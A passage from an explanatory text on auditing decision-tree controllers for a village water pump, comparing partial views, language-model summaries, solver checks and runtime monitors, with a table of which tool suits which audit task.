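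A partial view also can't show that a fault is absent. Even if none of the ten branches on the screen runs the pump above 95 per cent, one of the others might. Jacobs and colleagues make the same point about Trustee, arguing that failing to find a fault doesn't show that a model can be trusted, although a single fault is enough to show that it can't.

An operator may not realise that the view omits the current state. If ten branches cover 95 per cent of decisions and the controller acts once a minute, about 72 decisions a day fall outside them. The display should clearly mark when this happens, because otherwise the operator may apply the nearest familiar branch. With Trustee, asking for more branches during an incident could also cause confusion, since running it again usually produces a different tree. An engineer can avoid this by saving the full tree and letting the operator open more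 of it.

### Summaries written by a language model

A language model can summarize a large tree for an operator in a page of plain English, but the summary is another approximation, and the operator can't easily tell where it is wrong. For example, a model might write that the village pump "fills the tank when power is cheap and stops before it overflows". A sensible policy would do this, but the original five-node tree has no rule to stop the pump before the tank overflows.

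In the experiments by Singh and colleagues and by Bashir and colleagues described earlier, language models made mistakes even with eight-leaf trees and with programs for a simple game. Neither experiment included a tree with hundreds of leaves, and newer models may do better. A summary can also be accurate but uninformative, like the explanation of the Ms. Pac-Man tree that only repeated the tests on the path.

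A second language model is a risky check on the summary, because both models may rely on the assumption that the controller behaves sensibly, a shortcut like the one Poché and colleagues found. A solver is a more independent check. An engineer can turn the sentence "the pump stops before the tank overflows" into the requirement that no leaf runs the pump when the level is above 95 per cent, and the solver will return the state with a level of 97 and a price of 6 cents as a counterexample. To check a statement about what the controller "usually" does, the engineer has to count its decisions in operation.

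This approach has two weaknesses. First, someone has to confirm that the formal requirement means the same as the sentence, and experiments by Siu and colleagues suggest that people often misjudge what such requirements allow. Second, the solver checks only what the summary contains, so it won't check a claim about overflowing if the summary doesn't mention it.

### Which substitute suits which task?

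The table lists the part of an audit that each substitute helps with. The user listed for each is a judgement based on the time and knowledge the substitute requires, because none of these studies compared the substitutes in a control room.

| Substitute | Task | Main user | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Finding a fault that someone has described | Engineer, before the controller goes into service | Faults that no requirement covers |
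| Runtime monitor | Noticing a broken requirement or assumption | Operator, during a shift | The reason for the controller's action |
| Current path | Tracing a decision and diagnosing an incident | Operator, during an alarm | What the controller will do next |
| Most-used branches | Describing ordinary behaviour and finding shortcuts | Engineer, or operator in training | Rare states |
| Tree of bad behaviour | Describing when a known fault occurs | Engineer | Faults that nobody has identified |
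| Language-model summary | Describing the whole policy | Operator, after an engineer has checked it | Errors and omissions in the text |

All of these tools work less well when controllers affect each other. In the earlier example, where a pump runs dry when the reservoir's valve closes, each controller's current path would be correct, and a solver could prove that each controller meets its own requirements. To find the fault in advance, an engineer would have to think to ask whether the pump can run while the valve is closed, then verify both controllers together with a model of the tank and the reservoir. An operator who had both paths on one screen could at least see that the valve closed because the reservoir was low and that the pump was still running because power was cheap.
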